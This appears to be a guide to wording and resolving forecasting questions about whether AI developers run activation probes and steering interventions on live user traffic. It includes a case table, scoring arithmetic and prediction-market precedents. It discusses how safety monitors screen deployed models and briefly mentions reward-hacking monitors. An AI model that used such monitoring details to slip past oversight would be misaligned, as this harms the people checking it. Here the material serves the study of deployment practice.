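1. An activation probe is a classifier that takes as input activations the served model has computed for the request. Classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features and retrained branches of the model count. Classifiers that read only text do not, and neither do verdicts that the model writes about its own conversation.
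2. A steering intervention changes the served model's activations while it answers. Changes to the prompt, the parameters or the training do not count. For steering, coverage means the share of requests that the trigger screens.
3. In a tool with several components, the component that reads or changes activations must meet the coverage requirement, and removing it must change some of the tool's decisions.
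4. User requests come from people or organisations outside Larkfield, for their own purposes. Tests, paid data work, stored conversations and use by Larkfield's staff or agents do not count. Services whose main function is to let users study or edit a model's internals do not count either.
5. The evidence must be public, come from an identifiable person or organisation, and appear by September 28, 2027.
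6. If a dated document describes the tool as a regular part of the service, the resolver assumes that it keeps running until a source reports otherwise.
7. Days on which the chatbot is unavailable do not count towards the 30 days and do not restart the count.
8. If public sources leave a required fact unproven, the question resolves No.

All dates are in UTC. Rule 6 is a compromise, because a company could switch a probe off after a week without telling anyone and the resolver would still count 30 days. But developers rarely publish the date a safeguard stopped, so without the rule almost nothing would meet the minimum period.

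The minimum share has a precedent in *Will GPT-5 be released before Apr 2024?*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold. GPT-5 had to be open to consumers in at least four of nine listed countries. If OpenAI was still rationing access at the deadline, the answer depended on whether a majority of its existing paying accounts had GPT-5. Another Manifold question, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, excluded test releases, such as anonymous models on a public comparison site, much as the middle and strict wordings exclude shadow runs.

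A company's announcement of a probe, such as an entry in a list of safeguards, should also count only if the probe is running. Polymarket's prediction market *Claude Mythos released by…?* similarly accepts a model's name on Anthropic's website as a public announcement only if the public can use that model.

The wordings name one company partly to save the resolver time. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Checking one developer's system cards and safety posts may fit within that limit, while a search covering "any AI company" wouldn't.

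### How the known cases resolve

The table applies the wordings to the public evidence as of late November 2026, with each case's developer, product and dates in place of Larkfield's. "Cannot tell" means the sources don't settle a required fact, so a resolver following rule 8 would answer No.

| Case | Broad | Middle | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in Claude's jailbreak cascade, December 2025 | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Anthropic's statements conflict on whether it refused anything |
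| Six cyber probes on Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No source gives their coverage or confirms blocking |
| Cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | They block requests, but their mechanism is unknown |
| Cyber probe on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | It screens all traffic and helps decide what to block |
| Claude's self-assessment | No | No | No | Claude writes the verdict as text |
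| Monitor on Anthropic staff's coding sessions | No | No | No | A second Claude model does the judging, and the users are staff |
| Autoencoder and steering in the Opus 4.6 audit | No | No | No | They ran on tests and stored conversations |
| Probes and retrained layers in Anthropic's 2025 study | No | No | No | They ran on stored prompts |
| Probes on user-facing Gemini | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Google hasn't published their coverage or what follows a flag |
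| Probes in Google DeepMind's published experiments | No | No | No | They ran on test sets |
| OpenAI's probes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | It is unclear whether they run on customers' requests |
| Goodfire's filter at Rakuten | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Neither company has clearly confirmed a live run |
| Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors | No | No | No | They ran on benchmark tasks |
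| Persona vectors in training, and Goodfire's training penalty | No | No | No | The server doesn't need them after training |
| Golden Gate Claude | Yes | No | No | It was online for one day |
| Hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 | Cannot tell | No | No | Its method is unknown, and it lasted days at most |
| Customers' products built on Ember or Wisent | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No named customer has confirmed live use |
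| Steering on Neuronpedia | No | No | No | The site exists for studying models |
| Tilde's steering for fuzz tests | No | No | No | Tilde demonstrated it on a research copy |

Only the cyber probe on Fable 5 and Opus 5 meets the strict wording. Its 30 days can be counted from Fable 5's release on 9 June only if service was uninterrupted. According to Polymarket's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by June 30* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, on 12 June in response to a US government directive. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by* (2026) shows that Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. A resolver would therefore have needed to know how long the interruption lasted before resolving Yes in late July.

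A date based on Opus 5 is safer. Its system card is dated 24 July, so the thirty-day period ended on 22 August, and under rule 6 the resolver can assume that the probe kept running between those dates.

### Asking for something that has not happened yet

A question writer should run a check like this before publishing. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The writer didn't know that Facebook had already added one before the question opened, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

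"Will any AI developer put an activation probe into production?" would have the same problem. Anthropic has already satisfied all three wordings, and Google satisfied the broad one in January 2026. Restricting the question to events in 2027 prevents the ambiguity but doesn't make it much more interesting, because it would resolve yes if Anthropic just left its probe running.

A more useful question would be about a second developer: "Will Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI meet the strict wording by June 30, 2027?" For Google and OpenAI, much of the uncertainty is whether they will publish the facts they have so far left out. A forecaster who thinks both companies already block responses with probes could still reasonably give a low probability.

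Steering leaves more to forecast because no known case meets the middle or strict wording, though Golden Gate Claude met the broad one in May 2024. To ask about steering alone, the writer can delete "activation probe" from the middle or strict wording and name a product. If both tools stay in the question, a new probe could resolve it even if every forecaster had been thinking about steering.

A question could also ask about a number, such as whether Google will publish the percentage of Gemini requests that its probes screen. The Metaculus checklist distinguishes questions about what a source will publish from questions about the true answer, and this one is about publication. The writer should specify whether "all requests" counts as a percentage, because if it does, Anthropic has already given one for Fable 5.

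Outside confirmation would be new for any of these companies, but the question has to define "outside". The introduction to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) states that probes "now run as production misuse monitors". *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes them as "increasingly used as runtime monitors for deployed LLMs". Both cite the Gemini paper in support, so neither is outside confirmation. The criteria should require a report on the probe from a person or organisation that examined the live system or its records.

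### Forecasting a question with loose wording

Most forecasters work with questions that somebody else worded, so they need to estimate both what will happen and how the resolver will read the question.

Resolvers sometimes read the same event differently. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, a law firm's article about ambiguity in prediction markets, describes a dispute over whether Cardi B had performed in a Super Bowl halftime show, where she briefly danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket decided that she had, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. Manifold's *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* let people forecast whether Kalshi's question about GPT-5 being "revealed" in 2024 would resolve the same way as Polymarket's question about its release.

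Suppose a question asks only whether "a second AI developer will deploy activation probes in production" by some date. The following figures are invented. A forecaster thinks the answer is 97% likely to be Yes if a shadow run counts, and 45% likely if the resolver applies the strict wording. They think there is an 80% chance that the resolver will read the question broadly and a 20% chance of a strict reading. Their forecast should be

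0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 45% = 86.6%

A common way to score a forecast is squared error, where lower is better. The error is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0.

| Forecast | Squared error if Yes | Squared error if No |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 86.6% | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the resolver reads the question strictly and answers No, the forecaster's error is 0.75. Someone who had assumed the strict reading, and agreed about everything else, would have forecast 45% and had an error of 0.20. But 86.6% was still the best single number given the three estimates, and it would have had a much smaller error than 45% if the answer had been Yes.

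The loose wording still has a cost. Compared with knowing the reading in advance, the forecaster's squared error is higher on average by

0.8 × (0.97 − 0.866)² + 0.2 × (0.866 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.043

About four-fifths of this comes from the strict reading, even though that reading has only a 20% chance. The forecast is also sensitive to the guess about how the resolver will read the question. If the chance of a broad reading were 50%, the forecast would be 71%, even with the same facts about the companies.

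In this example, the chance that a second developer will protect its users with a probe is 45%, not 86.6%. A forecaster who publishes the 86.6% figure for other people to use should therefore give the separate estimates too.

It helps to ask for a clarification early. Metaculus is more willing to clarify a question that has not been open for long, because forecasters can still easily update their forecasts. Once a question has closed, Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about wording that nobody raised earlier.

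### Late disclosure

A company can do something before a deadline and report it afterwards. One Polymarket question asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June, according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026).

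Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that the market had attracted more than $60 million in trading and that the dispute went to a vote. Voters could choose No, based on the announcement date, or Yes, based on the sale date. The market settled as No, and two traders sued. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they allege that Polymarket changed the rules after the sale.

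Either date would have worked if the question had stated it from the start. Model wordings for probes should set two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. In the Larkfield drafts, the 30 days must end by 30 June, and the evidence can appear up to 90 days later. If the earlier Larkfield question, with its deadline of 30 November, had allowed a similar period for evidence, the company's report of 15 December would have changed the answer from No to Yes.

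A 90-day wait for disclosures is a compromise between missing real deployments and keeping forecasters waiting. Some disclosures will still come too late, but waiting even a month or two can matter. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a post by a Manifold employee, Bing's chatbot was already using GPT-4 in February 2023, but OpenAI concealed this well enough that Manifold's market on it stayed at 50–60%.

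If the evidence appears after the second date, the resolution should stand. Metaculus does re-resolve questions, but for errors "given the information available at the time", and a resolver who answered No because nothing had been published made no such error.

### Withdrawn tools

Under all three wordings, a tool still counts if the company removes it after it has met the requirement. A tool removed after 12 days fails the middle and strict wordings, unless the company restores it and it then runs for 30 consecutive days before the period ends.

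The resolver has to distinguish between removing the tool and suspending the model. Suppose a probe screens all of Larkfield's requests for 20 days, the chatbot goes offline for two weeks, and the probe then screens all requests for another 10 days. Under rule 7, this counts as 30 days. If the chatbot had stayed online for those two weeks with the probe switched off, the count would have restarted and Larkfield would need 20 more days, because handling unscreened requests would have shown that it could do without the probe.

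A question about current use should also require a source dated close to the day it asks about. Polymarket wrote new questions about the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead of reusing the ones about their release. Fable 5 had to become publicly accessible in the United States again, while for Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, one American partner regaining access would be enough.

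### Conflicting statements

When sources disagree about a tool, the resolver can work through these steps in order:

1. Check that the statements describe the same tool, model and dates. If they don't, there may be no conflict.
2. Use the developer's own text instead of a press paraphrase. If an outside auditor examined the tool itself and contradicts the developer, use the auditor's finding.
3. Let an explicit correction replace the statement it corrects. A new edition that merely leaves something out is not a correction.
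4. If the conflict remains, count only what the statements agree on and treat the rest as unproven.

Under the third step, the original list of possible methods for Fable 5's hidden safeguard still counts as evidence, because Anthropic omitted the list from its revised card without correcting it.

The December run on Claude reaches the fourth step. The only point common to the statements is that the probe ran on production traffic, so the question resolves Yes under the broad wording and No under the other two.

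Without a rule for this conflict, the resolution would depend on the platform. Metaculus would normally resolve the question as "Ambiguous", and nobody would receive a score. Manifold's moderators may choose an answer to an unclear question if all three who review it agree that one interpretation is clearly stronger. Otherwise they cancel the question.

Resolving an unclear case as No will sometimes be wrong, because a probe may have blocked responses even though the developer described it badly. But developers describe their safeguards vaguely so often that cancelling every unclear case would waste a large share of the forecasts. Metaculus accepts some questions where a high burden of proof favours No, provided that the question can clearly resolve either way. Here a single dated sentence from the developer can be enough for a Yes.
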